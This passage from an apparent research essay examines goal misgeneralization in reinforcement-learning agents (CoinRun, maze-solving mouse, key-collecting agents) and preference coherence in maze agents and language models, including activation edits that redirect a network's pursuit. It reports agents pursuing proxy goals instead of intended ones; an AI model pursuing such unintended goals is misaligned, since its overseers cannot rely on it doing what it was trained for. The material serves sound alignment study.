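| Coin moved to the middle | Goes to the coin (failed) | Runs past the coin to the wall (held) | Runs past the coin to the wall (held) | Runs past the coin to the wall (held) |
| End wall permeable | Goes to the coin (failed) | Stays at the wall or returns to it (failed) | Goes through and continues (held) | Goes through and continues (held) |
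| Level mirrored, controls unchanged | Goes left to the coin (untested) | Goes left to the end wall (untested) | Stays at the right-hand edge (untested) | No firm prediction (untested) |
| Start position moved beyond a permeable wall | Goes back left to the coin (untested) | Goes back left to the wall (untested) | Goes further right (untested) | Goes right if the ground looks familiar (untested) |
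| Only route to the right begins with steps to the left | Takes the detour (untested) | Takes the detour (untested) | Takes the detour (untested) | Gets stuck (untested) |

The last two columns match in both tested rows, so the best-known experiments on goal misgeneralization leave the likelihood ratio between a goal of moving right and a set of rightward habits close to 1. The ratio was similar for the maze agent with the blue door and the red ball. Langosco and colleagues' agent-versus-device calculation in a gridworld doesn't distinguish the two either, because scripts generated the paths.

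The detour would be the most useful addition because it is the only change in the table that clearly separates the last two columns. The tester would need to check separately that the agent can move left over that kind of ground, because the training levels may never have required it.

Changing the start position can distinguish between the four accounts only if they predict different behavior from the new position. If the character starts halfway along an ordinary level, all four predict that it will run to the coin.

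Mirroring the level may not be a clean test. A mirrored wall faces the other way, so an agent that seeks a tall wall facing left might not treat it as the same thing. The agent might also fail to interpret the mirrored image. In a conference presentation of their work, Langosco and colleagues give an example in which changing only the picture's contrast made a CoinRun agent incompetent.

### The yellow gem and the red line

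In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not rely on a fixed position. They then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. This suggests that the agent's goal was "something yellow" rather than "a line".

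*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a problem with this reading. The agent sees a shrunken version of the maze, in which the line was invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. If those chances are independent, an agent with no preference that goes to whichever object it can see would pick the gem about 65 per cent of the time. The preference for the gem is real, but the 89 per cent should be compared with 65 per cent rather than 50.

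They then built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained 100 agents in it, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred it, but others still chose the gem.

The explanation lies largely in how computers represent colour. An image reaches the network as separate grids of red, green and blue values. Yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either grid. An agent that relies on green can see a green line but hardly sees a red one, so its choice of the gem over a red line is not evidence that it prefers colour to shape. Across individual agents, choices between green and red lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in choices between the gem and the red line.

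Many agents were therefore responding to something narrower than "yellow", the experimenters' name for their goal. A tester who considers only "yellow" and "line" as candidate goals could see an agent switch between them when the line turns green and conclude that it has no consistent goal, even though "whatever is bright in the green grid" might predict both choices. Results also depend on the seed, so a finding about one trained agent may not hold for another trained the same way.

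### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which, unlike in the mazes so far, the proxy did not perfectly match the true goal during training. The agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest, but it is rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it could find did well.

The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless and the delay reduced its time-discounted reward. Langosco and colleagues summarize its behaviour as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

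The agent's response to the key display fits heuristics better than a goal of owning keys. The game shows collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, outside the maze. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the level trying to reach those pictures and left the remaining chests closed. A habit of approaching anything that looks like a key would produce this behavior. An agent that wants more keys might do the same, but only if it mistook the display for keys it didn't already have.

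Useless keys also affect language model agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested one in grid worlds. The agent solved every level where a key opened a door on the way to the goal, but in other levels, where the key served no purpose, its presence still systematically affected the agent's path.

### Other proxies, and how far they carry

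Shah and colleagues collected examples from other kinds of systems. They count a goal as consistent with a model's behaviour if the behaviour achieves that goal well, and they accept that several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour. A model doesn't have to represent a goal internally to meet their definition of misgeneralization, but it must have been capable of pursuing the intended goal after the change. This requirement separates misgeneralization from inability.

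The researchers came closest to testing a series of changes with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it. At test time, the agent also followed a partner that moved at random and one that always chose a bad order, even though its observations included the penalties it was receiving. The goal "follow the partner" therefore described the agent's behaviour with three kinds of partner, on routes with obstacles it had to navigate around. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, and no goal described what it did.

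This record is more impressive than CoinRun's, but a heuristic could also follow a partner well. Training included a separate task of predicting the partner's position relative to the agent, which would supply the cue such a heuristic needs.

The same ambiguity appears in a language model. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had two unknowns, and the model was supposed to ask for their values before answering. It also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it asked questions like "What's 6?" before answering. These results fit a goal of asking at least one question before answering, but they also fit copying the format of the examples.

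In another environment from Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then played for 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. It could have pursued shields more single-mindedly, though, and Shah and colleagues place its goal partway between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present. This looks like the context-weighted case, but a fixed ranking that values both items would produce the same totals. Telling the two apart would require varying the number of monsters and measuring how many apples the agent gives up for a shield each time.

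Shah and colleagues designed many of these examples to produce misgeneralization, and they note that such examples provide little information about how common it is.

### How few agents have faced many changes

Very few studies follow one agent's goal through many different changes. No published study appears to have put one CoinRun agent through all the changes in the table, and the results in the two rows that have them date from 2022.

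*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest recent collection of altered games, with more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. Trained agents were tested on 17 of the games, with one to four variations of each. Most of the variations make the game no harder for people. For example, one stops all the traffic in a game about crossing a road. Every type of agent scored significantly worse overall on the variations, but these scores don't show whether an agent kept the same proxy goal from one variation to the next.

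Simplifying a game is a good way to control for incompetence, because any new failure can't be due to added difficulty. In Pong, for example, agents had learned to judge the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball. They did worse when that paddle stopped moving. This is evidence that they relied on a cue, but they may have used the cue to pursue a goal. An agent with the goal of returning the ball will also miss if it misjudges where the ball is. We can't tell from a lower score whether the agent pursued another goal, pursued the same one with bad information or stopped pursuing any goal.

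Studies that track which goal an agent pursues use very simple worlds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek put each of 512 agents through 11 choices between two objects. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses what it calls a deliberately controlled toy setting to examine how agents trained to pursue one goal object, or two different ones in sequence, behave in new environments.

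Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested several trained policies in their cheese maze, placing the cheese in 122 different positions while keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed. Policies trained with more distinguishing levels, or with methods that seek out the levels where the agent falls furthest short, reached the cheese from a larger share of positions. Some policies succeeded when the cheese was in one part of the maze and failed when it was in another. A fixed goal of reaching the corner explains the successes only where the cheese lay on the way, and a fixed goal of reaching the cheese explains the failures only if the mouse couldn't find a route.

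## The maze agent that goes sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner

An agent that reaches the cheese in some mazes and not in others could be switching between goals, ranking all outcomes on a single scale, or following habits. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the behaviour and activations of one such agent in detail and concluded that it pursues several goals depending on the context.

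### The mazes and the decision square

The agent is a mouse in a Procgen maze, controlled by a 3.5-million-parameter network that Langosco and colleagues trained. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and sees the whole maze as a small image. In training, the cheese lay somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right, so going to the corner square was not enough to reach it. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. They also trained networks with smaller and larger cheese regions, and those trained with a 1-by-1 or 2-by-2 region did not pursue cheese elsewhere.

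Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The routes from the start to the cheese and to the top-right corner usually begin together and then split at what the paper calls the decision square. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in its training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these. In the rest it often went towards the top right, though in some mazes it reached neither place.

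This is some evidence against the simplest heuristics. The corridors are winding, so a mouse that only stepped towards anything yellow would keep getting stuck at walls.

### Three features that predict the choice

The researchers then tried to predict whether the mouse would get the cheese, using logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. They fitted it on 80 per cent of the mazes and tested it on the rest. Three features had stable effects:

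- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of these was larger. Together they predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". That removes more than a third of the errors. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because the policy picks its moves at random from the probabilities it computes.

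Mini and colleagues take this predictability as evidence that the mouse's goals depend on context. It does show that the mouse isn't choosing between cheese and corner by chance. But distances would also predict the choices of an agent with a single ranking that prefers sooner rewards to later ones, so the argument must depend on which distances matter.

### Walking distance and straight-line distance

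Suppose an agent values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 15, and multiplies each value by 0.95 for every step needed to reach it. The agent starts at the decision square in each of two mazes. In both, the corner is 14 squares to the right and 2 up, and the cheese is 6 steps away. In the first maze, a straight corridor leads down to the cheese. In the second, the cheese is 2 squares to the left, but a wall blocks the direct path and the corridor loops around it.

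| | Straight corridor | Looping corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the cheese | 6 | 6 |
| Steps to the corner | 16 | 16 |
| Straight line from cheese to corner | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | 6 | 2 |
| Discounted value of the cheese | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Discounted value of the corner | 6.6 | 6.6 |

This agent prefers the cheese in both mazes, but it would prefer the corner in both if it valued the corner more highly. No choice of values makes it treat the two mazes differently, because each plan takes as many steps in one maze as in the other.

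Now suppose seeing cheese nearby strengthens the mouse's tendency to seek it. It might then go to the cheese with probability 0.5 in the first maze and 0.8 in the second. The regression seems to show this pattern, since straight-line distance to the cheese helps predict the outcome even when walking distance is held constant. Mini and colleagues describe the mouse's pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated". Alex Turner, who supervised the study, had used shard theory to predict the effect before the project began, which makes the result more impressive than a pattern noticed afterwards.

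### How well the straight-line effect holds up

This is also the least certain of the three effects. Cheese that is close in a straight line is usually a short walk away too (the correlation is 0.886), so the effects of the two distances are very hard to separate in the data. Dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese lowers accuracy from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent, and dropping the walking distance lowers it even less. But the researchers had other evidence that walking distance matters. When they edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse reliably became less likely to turn towards the cheese. Edits that changed the straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results.

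Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, discusses these doubts in a forum post, *Behavioral statistics for a maze-solving agent*. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese caused no loss of accuracy. The post calls the evidence for an effect of this distance weak and notes that Turner would no longer make it a headline result, though the paper's main text is less cautious.

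The paper's appendix also repeats the regression on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions. In all 13, the agent was less likely to get the cheese when the walking distance was greater and when the cheese was farther from the corner. The straight-line distance to the cheese had the expected effect in nine networks, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. Each regression used only about 550 mazes, so it could easily miss a weak effect.

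Even a solid effect would have another explanation. The network has to estimate walking distances from an image, and it may do this badly, relying partly on how close things look. An agent with a single discounted ranking would then also favour cheese that looks close.

### A single ranking that might fit

The distance from the cheese to the corner is the best predictor of whether the mouse goes to the cheese. Without it, prediction accuracy falls to 75.9 per cent. Fixed values for the cheese and the corner don't explain why this distance matters so much, but Grietzer suggests a slightly richer utility function that might. On every turn, the mouse receives some value for being near the top right, plus a constant amount if it is on the cheese's square. It doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode, and it discounts the future. Such a mouse would lose little value by visiting cheese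 near the corner and a lot by visiting cheese far from it. Because of the discounting, it would also be less inclined to go to cheese that is a long walk away.

One ranking could therefore account for both of the well-supported effects, but not the doubtful one. The statistics count against "get the cheese" and "reach the corner" as the mouse's only goal, but they favour context-weighted goals over a unified objective only slightly. Grietzer is somewhat sceptical that a unified objective would predict the mouse's choices well, but thinks it deserves "a fair shot". The post does not fit one to the data.

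Grietzer and Turner had two other reasons for preferring the shard description. They thought that any utility function that fit the mouse's behavior would probably be a strange mixture of maze properties, and that shards could describe the behavior more compactly. They also suspected that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a single maze. The regressions can't test this because they use only one choice per maze. A better test would compare the mouse's choices at many squares of the same maze. If it regularly turned into the corridor leading to the cheese and then turned back halfway, that would be hard to explain with a fixed ranking, since the cheese would only have become closer.

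### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues inspected them by eye and found 11 whose high values followed the cheese around the maze. This alone is weak evidence about the network's goals, because the position of the cheese is easy to read from such networks. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) reports that probes trained on another network for the same game detected cheese at a chosen square with about 99 per cent accuracy in many layers.

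To see whether the 11 channels affect behaviour, the researchers replaced their activations with those from a different maze. The swap changed the mouse's most probable move at the decision square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the choice mostly through the position of the cheese, but they carry some other information too. The average change in move probabilities over all squares differed less between the two cases, at 1.26 per cent with the cheese elsewhere and 0.88 per cent with it in the same place.

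They then set just one of the 32,768 activations to +5.5, at a chosen spot in one channel, which often made the mouse go to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct route. In 13-by-13 mazes the average was 0.647, or 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are averages per move, not success rates for whole routes. At 0.647 per move, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1 time in 77. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

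This striking result does little to separate the hypotheses. The edit changes where the network registers the cheese. A mouse with a unified objective, context-weighted goals, or a good set of cheese-approaching heuristics would go to the wrong place if it misperceived the cheese. Turner counts a change in where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is as a change to its motivation, arguing that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations like these. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but the edit doesn't change whatever weighs the cheese against the corner. The mouse sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

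The researchers also measured how the network's activations differed with and without cheese in a maze, and subtracted this "cheese vector" as the mouse moved. The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the vector had no effect. In many mazes, subtracting it had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and hiding the cheese would also stop a mouse with a unified objective from seeking it. A similar "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to go to the corner when added, but not less likely when subtracted. The two edits didn't interfere with each other when combined, which suggests that the influences of the cheese and the corner are at least partly separate inside the network.

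### Whether the corner is a goal at all

Later studies of the same network give some support to an interpretation that involves more heuristics. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* examined the last layer of channels and found one that signals "go up" and another that signals "go right". When the cheese was in the region where it appeared during training, a strong signal almost always pointed along the route to the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, the signals often pointed towards the corner instead, and the mouse still followed them. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, setting the "go up" channel to zero raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40 to 52 per cent.

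The post's hypothesis is that many components each push for a move, and the policy takes the move with the strongest combined push. But every policy must eventually turn its decision into a direction, so we'd expect direction signals in the last layers even if a single ranking produced them. And a mouse that is less inclined to go up will do better when the cheese is at the bottom.

*Exploring shard-like behavior* reports a more informative result from mazes with no inner walls. Without cheese, the mouse was clearly drawn to the top right only when it was near the edges and corners. In the middle, it had no distinct preference for any direction. A mouse that valued being near the corner should have headed up and right from there, since nothing was in the way. Incompetence is a less likely explanation, even though an open maze looks very different from the training mazes, because the mouse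 moved decisively towards the same corner from a good part of the maze when the experimenter put cheese there. The lack of preference in the middle therefore counts against Grietzer's richer utility function and against the idea that the corner is one of two competently pursued goals. The pull to the corner may be closer to a set of habits that depend on nearby walls.

Cheese, too, affected the mouse's moves mainly when it was close. Probes could detect cheese from every layer tested, even when the mouse was far away, so the network represented distant cheese, but this had little effect on the mouse's moves. This fits a perceptual trigger, though steep discounting of future reward would look similar in a maze without walls, where walking distance and straight-line distance are nearly the same.

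The dedicated cheese channels may also be specific to this game. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studied a smaller network that had learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before reaching a gem. It found that the same channels responded to all the targets, at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer switched the agent's usual first choice from the blue key to the green one. The post warns that such edits push activations outside their normal range, so they may not reflect how the network normally selects a target.

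### Different training and stronger agents

One commenter on Grietzer's post argued that the mouse's mixed behaviour comes from narrow training and a weak network. The commenter thought the mouse would have learned to find cheese nearly everywhere if the training mazes had also put cheese in, say, the bottom-right corner. As agents improve, the commenter expected a single cheese-finding goal to predict their behaviour better than shards.

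Turner replied that the network was not weak. It got the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a network with a quarter of the channels per layer. Turner also expected that the mouse would still go sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner after many small changes to training. Even a mouse trained with cheese in a 15-by-15 region, which covers the whole of many of the smaller mazes, sometimes went to the top right. But Turner could find only a few such cases, and agreed that scattering the training cheese over 25 squares throughout the maze might well produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker.

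Training left open how strongly the mouse should pursue cheese far from the corner. The mixture may be a result of that gap, so we shouldn't necessarily expect it whenever training is more varied. Repeating the regressions on agents trained with different shares of randomly placed cheese, like those of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, would show whether the effects of distance fade gradually as that share increases or the mouse switches to a single goal.

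The commenter also proposed testing DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses that model's internal state to choose moves. The commenter would have bet at even odds that it would get the cheese more than 90 per cent of the time in the test mazes. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by a rate above 90 per cent and very surprised by one above 99. Turner added that an agent can choose by modelling consequences and still be made of shards, so a planning agent would refute shard theory only if it also optimized the same objective in every situation. Nobody in the thread reported running the experiment.

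## How trained agents choose between objects they never saw together

The maze mouse chose between two places, and however often an agent picks each of two options, its choices fit some ranking. With three or more options, choices can contradict each other. For example, an agent might prefer crosses to rings and rings to diamonds, yet diamonds to crosses. Such contradictions should be rare if an agent has a unified objective, so looking for them seems a natural test. Jason Brown and Edward Young ran such a test on about 300 agents for *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

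### One object in training, two in the test

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which every square has a 20 per cent chance of being a wall. The agent sees the maze from above and moves one square at a time. It gains 1 point for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 points for each move that doesn't reach it. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal object or after 200 moves.

The goal object is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring, which makes 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different one of the eight red and black objects as a second goal. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. None of them saw two objects in the same maze during training.

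Each test maze held two objects. A new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) brought the total to 24 objects and 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

### One score per object

An agent's choices are coherent, in the sense used here, if we can give each object a score such that

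P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Suppose an agent picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 73 per cent of the time. A 73 per cent chance corresponds to a score difference of 1, so A scores 1 above B and 2 above C. The agent should therefore pick A over C about 88 per cent of the time. Multiplying the odds gives the same result, since 2.7 times 2.7 is about 7.3, and odds of 7.3 to 1 are about 88 per cent. If the agent picked A over C only half the time, no set of scores would fit all three rates.

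An agent's 24 scores have to account for 276 pairs, so they can easily fail to fit. Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three-quarters of its pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73 per cent of these held-out pairs, where chance would give 50 per cent. That figure excludes near-ties, where the agent reached the two objects at rates less than 10 percentage points apart, and includes 190 further agents, whose training included mazes with a second, unrewarded object. Researchers fit similar scores to language models' answers.

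Predicting which object wins is easier than predicting how often it wins. In the example, a prediction that A beats C would count as correct whether A won 60 or 99 per cent of the time. The high accuracy is therefore good evidence that most agents' choices follow a consistent order, but weaker evidence for the logistic rule. On held-out pairs, the predicted rates were off by about 9 percentage points on average.

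Some of that error may come from accidents. In a similar maze experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for one object stepped on a second, invisible one about 20 per cent of the time. At that rate, an agent that always heads for the object it ranks higher would appear to choose A over B, B over C and A over C 80 per cent of the time each. Given the first two rates, the logistic rule predicts 94 per cent for A over C, so an agent with a strict ranking would not fit the rule.

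### What the scores depend on

Brown and Young measured how much an agent values a feature such as "red" by averaging its scores over all the red objects. They found three patterns.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Of all the features, crosses had the most influence and black had the least, perhaps because the walls were also black. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The reward doesn't explain this difference, because colour and shape identified the goal equally well in both cases.

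Values from the first training stage also persist after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. The second stage contained no blue things or diamonds, so the agent never lost reward by going to one, and little in the training would have removed the preference. This shows that fine-tuning, which can also serve as a test of what a model has learned, may add a preference without replacing the old one.

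Finally, existing values block new ones. After an agent trained on red diamonds was then trained on red crosses, it valued red more than before but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. The first agent could already find a red cross by going to whatever was red, so the new training taught it little about the shape. Reversing the order of two goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but made little difference otherwise.

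Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a single random seed for each agent, so the individual cases are less reliable than the averages. Of the 512 agents they trained to reach a white line, only one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and a single run could produce such an outlier by chance.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from the list of goals it had trained on. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, w, and simulates how training changes w.

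1. Describe each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if not, so a red cross has two 1s.
2. Calculate the object's value as v = φ · Sw. The table S controls how fast the agent comes to value each feature and how much learning about one feature affects the others.
3. When the goal is the only object in the maze, let the simulated agent reach it with probability p = e^v / (1 + e^v).
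4. Adjust w in small steps to increase p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The first term rewards success. The second is largest at p = 0.5, so it stops v from growing without limit. With enough steps, v settles at 1/τ.
5. Start the second stage with the w left over from the first.
6. For a test maze with objects A and B, predict that the agent reaches A with probability e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither.

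A simplified case shows how this reproduces persistence and blocking. Suppose the agent learns about all features equally fast, every value starts at 0, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.4. Training on red diamonds gives red 0.7 and diamond 0.7. When training switches to red crosses, red already supplies 0.7 of the 1.4, and red and cross split the remaining 0.7 equally. The agent ends up with 1.05 for red, 0.7 for diamond and 0.35 for cross. If it had trained only on red crosses, cross would have 0.7.

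In the real model, S makes some features faster to learn than others. If w started at zero, the fitted S would give the shape about two-thirds of a red cross's value but only 44 per cent of a red diamond's. This matches the preferences of the two agents described above. The model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents: 55 in S, plus τ and the starting value of w.

The table gives the average prediction error for several versions, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed rates. A perfect prediction scores 0.

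| Prediction method | Error |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for A, B and neither | 0.368 |
| Simulate only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Simulate both stages as if they happened together | 0.153 |
| Simulate the stages in order (the full model) | 0.151 |
| Fit colour and shape values to each agent's own choices | 0.125 |
| Fit a separate score for every object to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

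The last two rows are lower bounds on error, because they use the choices that the other methods must predict. The full model closes most of the gap between guessing and the first of these bounds, and it does almost as well on training histories left out of the fitting. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was 0.185, about half that of guessing.

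Leaving out the first stage makes the model's predictions much worse, but leaving out the order of the stages barely changes them, so order effects must be small overall. The full model correctly predicts the preferred object in 88 per cent of clear cases, or 79 per cent when the rates exclude episodes in which the agent reached neither object. It predicts an agent's relative preferences among objects somewhat better than the agent's overall tendency to pursue them.

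### A ranking without any evaluation of outcomes

Brown and Young call the coherence of these preferences a non-trivial finding, since nothing in training required it. But coherence is weak evidence of a unified objective, because an agent without one could show it too. Suppose an agent is simply drawn towards certain shapes and colours, with a strength of 2 for crosses, 1 for rings, 1 for red and 0 for blue. Adding these gives a pull of 3 for a red cross, 2 for a blue cross and 1 for a blue ring. If the agent usually goes to the object with the stronger pull, its choices will follow a consistent ranking of all three. If the probability of each choice is a logistic function of the difference in pull, the choices will fit the scores exactly. The agent can do all this without comparing the outcomes of reaching each object.

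The errors in the table suggest that adding one value for colour to one for shape would account for most of the choices. This simple sum achieves nearly nine-tenths of the improvement over guessing that a separate score for each object achieves. A learned objective could also add up colours and shapes, so this isn't evidence against one. But it is reasonable to expect an additive pull from an agent that only learned to approach one object at a time.

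Coherence is evidence against the hypothesis that an agent has an unrelated response to each pair of objects, because such an agent would have scored about 50 per cent on the held-out pairs. But that hypothesis was never very plausible for agents that had not seen any pairs. If this much coherence has a probability of 0.9 under a unified objective and 0.8 under additive attraction, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1 in favour of a unified objective.

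The test also provides little evidence about context-weighted goals, because each rate is an average over 100 mazes. An agent might prefer red things when they are close and crosses otherwise, and its averages could still fit one set of scores. Fitting the scores separately for mazes with nearby objects and mazes with distant ones would show whether the agent's order of preference changes with distance.

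### Telling attraction from pursuit

These agents find their way around walls, but only a fifth of the squares are blocked, so an agent that steps towards an object and sidesteps obstacles would often succeed. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that follows a similar rule. It heads for any food it detects and veers left or right at random when it gets stuck. The program did about as well as a trained version of DreamerV3 with 200 million parameters at collecting ten pieces of food in an open arena.

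Attraction to the object would be less able to explain a detour that begins by heading away from it, like the one proposed for CoinRun. Psychologists have given animals such tests for over a century, and Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, count at least 96 species. They also caution against reading too much into success. In a task copied from an experiment on chicks, 22 of 24 robots chose a correct compartment after turning away from the goal, although the robots had no map and no stored goal position. Exploration and the shape of the enclosure were enough. A tester should therefore check whether the agent takes the short route on its first attempt, and compare it with a program that just follows walls.

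Failures also need careful interpretation, because an agent can have the goal and know how to reach it but still fail. Many species, for example, get around an opaque barrier more easily than an almost identical transparent one, apparently because the sight of the reward draws them straight towards it and into the barrier.

Experimenters can also test whether the agent weighs objects against the distance it must walk to reach them by lengthening the route to one object without moving it, as Mini and colleagues did with the mouse's cheese. Suppose six extra steps lower the red cross's score by 1. If the agent subtracts a fixed amount per step, six extra steps should also lower the blue ring's score by 1, and the same amount per step should predict the agent's choices in new mazes. An agent attracted to whatever looks close should hardly respond to the longer route.

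Delayed penalties would further distinguish the accounts. The tester could first teach the agent in empty mazes that certain squares carry a penalty, then put those squares near the end of the direct route to its favourite object, leaving a clear route that begins by heading away from the object. An agent that evaluates outcomes should take the clear route from the start, as long as the penalty outweighs the extra steps. An agent driven by attraction should set off along the direct route and react to the penalty squares only when it reaches them, if at all.

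A changed layout can even make approaching the object the wrong thing to do. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put hungry chicks in a runway with a food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. To reach the food, a chick had to walk away from it. Over ten days of trials, the chicks mostly chased the cup away. They succeeded in 35 per cent of trials when only the cup moved and 22 per cent when the surroundings moved with it. Control chicks, whose cup moved half as far as they did, succeeded in 99 and 94 per cent of trials under the same two conditions. When the machinery that moved the cup was switched off, every group reached the food at least 96 per cent of the time. The chicks that failed were therefore strong enough to reach the food and wanted it, but their way of getting it was largely automatic.

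Running the same experiment on Brown and Young's agents would be unfair without more training. Their networks see one image at a time and have no memory, so they could not discover within an episode that the object moves when they do. Rearranging the walls is fairer because the image shows everything the agent needs to find the new route. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* offers a way to score the results. It compares the paths of rats and humans with those of several simulated agents in a maze with a hidden goal and barriers that changed repeatedly. It reports that both species most resembled an agent that stores which places tend to follow which, while humans also showed some features of one that searches ahead through possible routes. With trained agents, the tester could add a simulated agent that moves only by attraction and see which simulation best predicts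 the new paths.

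## Whether language models' preferences stay the same across contexts

Brown and Young could predict most of a maze agent's choices from one score per object. Other researchers have tried the same with language models, using answers to "A or B?" questions instead of maze moves. The ranking they infer is an elicited preference, which may or may not motivate the model's work. If the ranking comes from a unified objective, it should stay the same whether the model is answering a plain question or writing a news article, as long as the options and their consequences are the same.

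### Fitting a utility scale to the answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the value placed on an outcome varies a little from one answer to the next. The utility of outcome x is a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The language model picks x over y when the draw for x is higher, which happens with probability

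P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.84.

Suppose the outcomes are receiving a parrot, a kayak or a horse, with means of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 and a variance of 0.5 each. The model should pick the kayak over the parrot with probability Φ(0.6), or 73 per cent, and the horse over the kayak equally often. It should pick the horse over the parrot with probability Φ(1.2), or 88 per cent. The logistic rule for the maze agents gave almost the same figures, but here each outcome has its own variance. If the horse's variance were 3.5, the model would pick it over the kayak only 62 per cent of the time.

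Fitting the scale involves finding the means and variances that make the recorded answers most probable. The test, as with the maze agents, is how well the fitted scale predicts the choices. For 500 outcomes, the scale uses 1,000 fitted numbers, a mean and a variance for each, to predict the choice in each of 124,750 possible pairs.

### Coherence that grows with scale

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders. A single utility scale predicted the answers better as model size increased.

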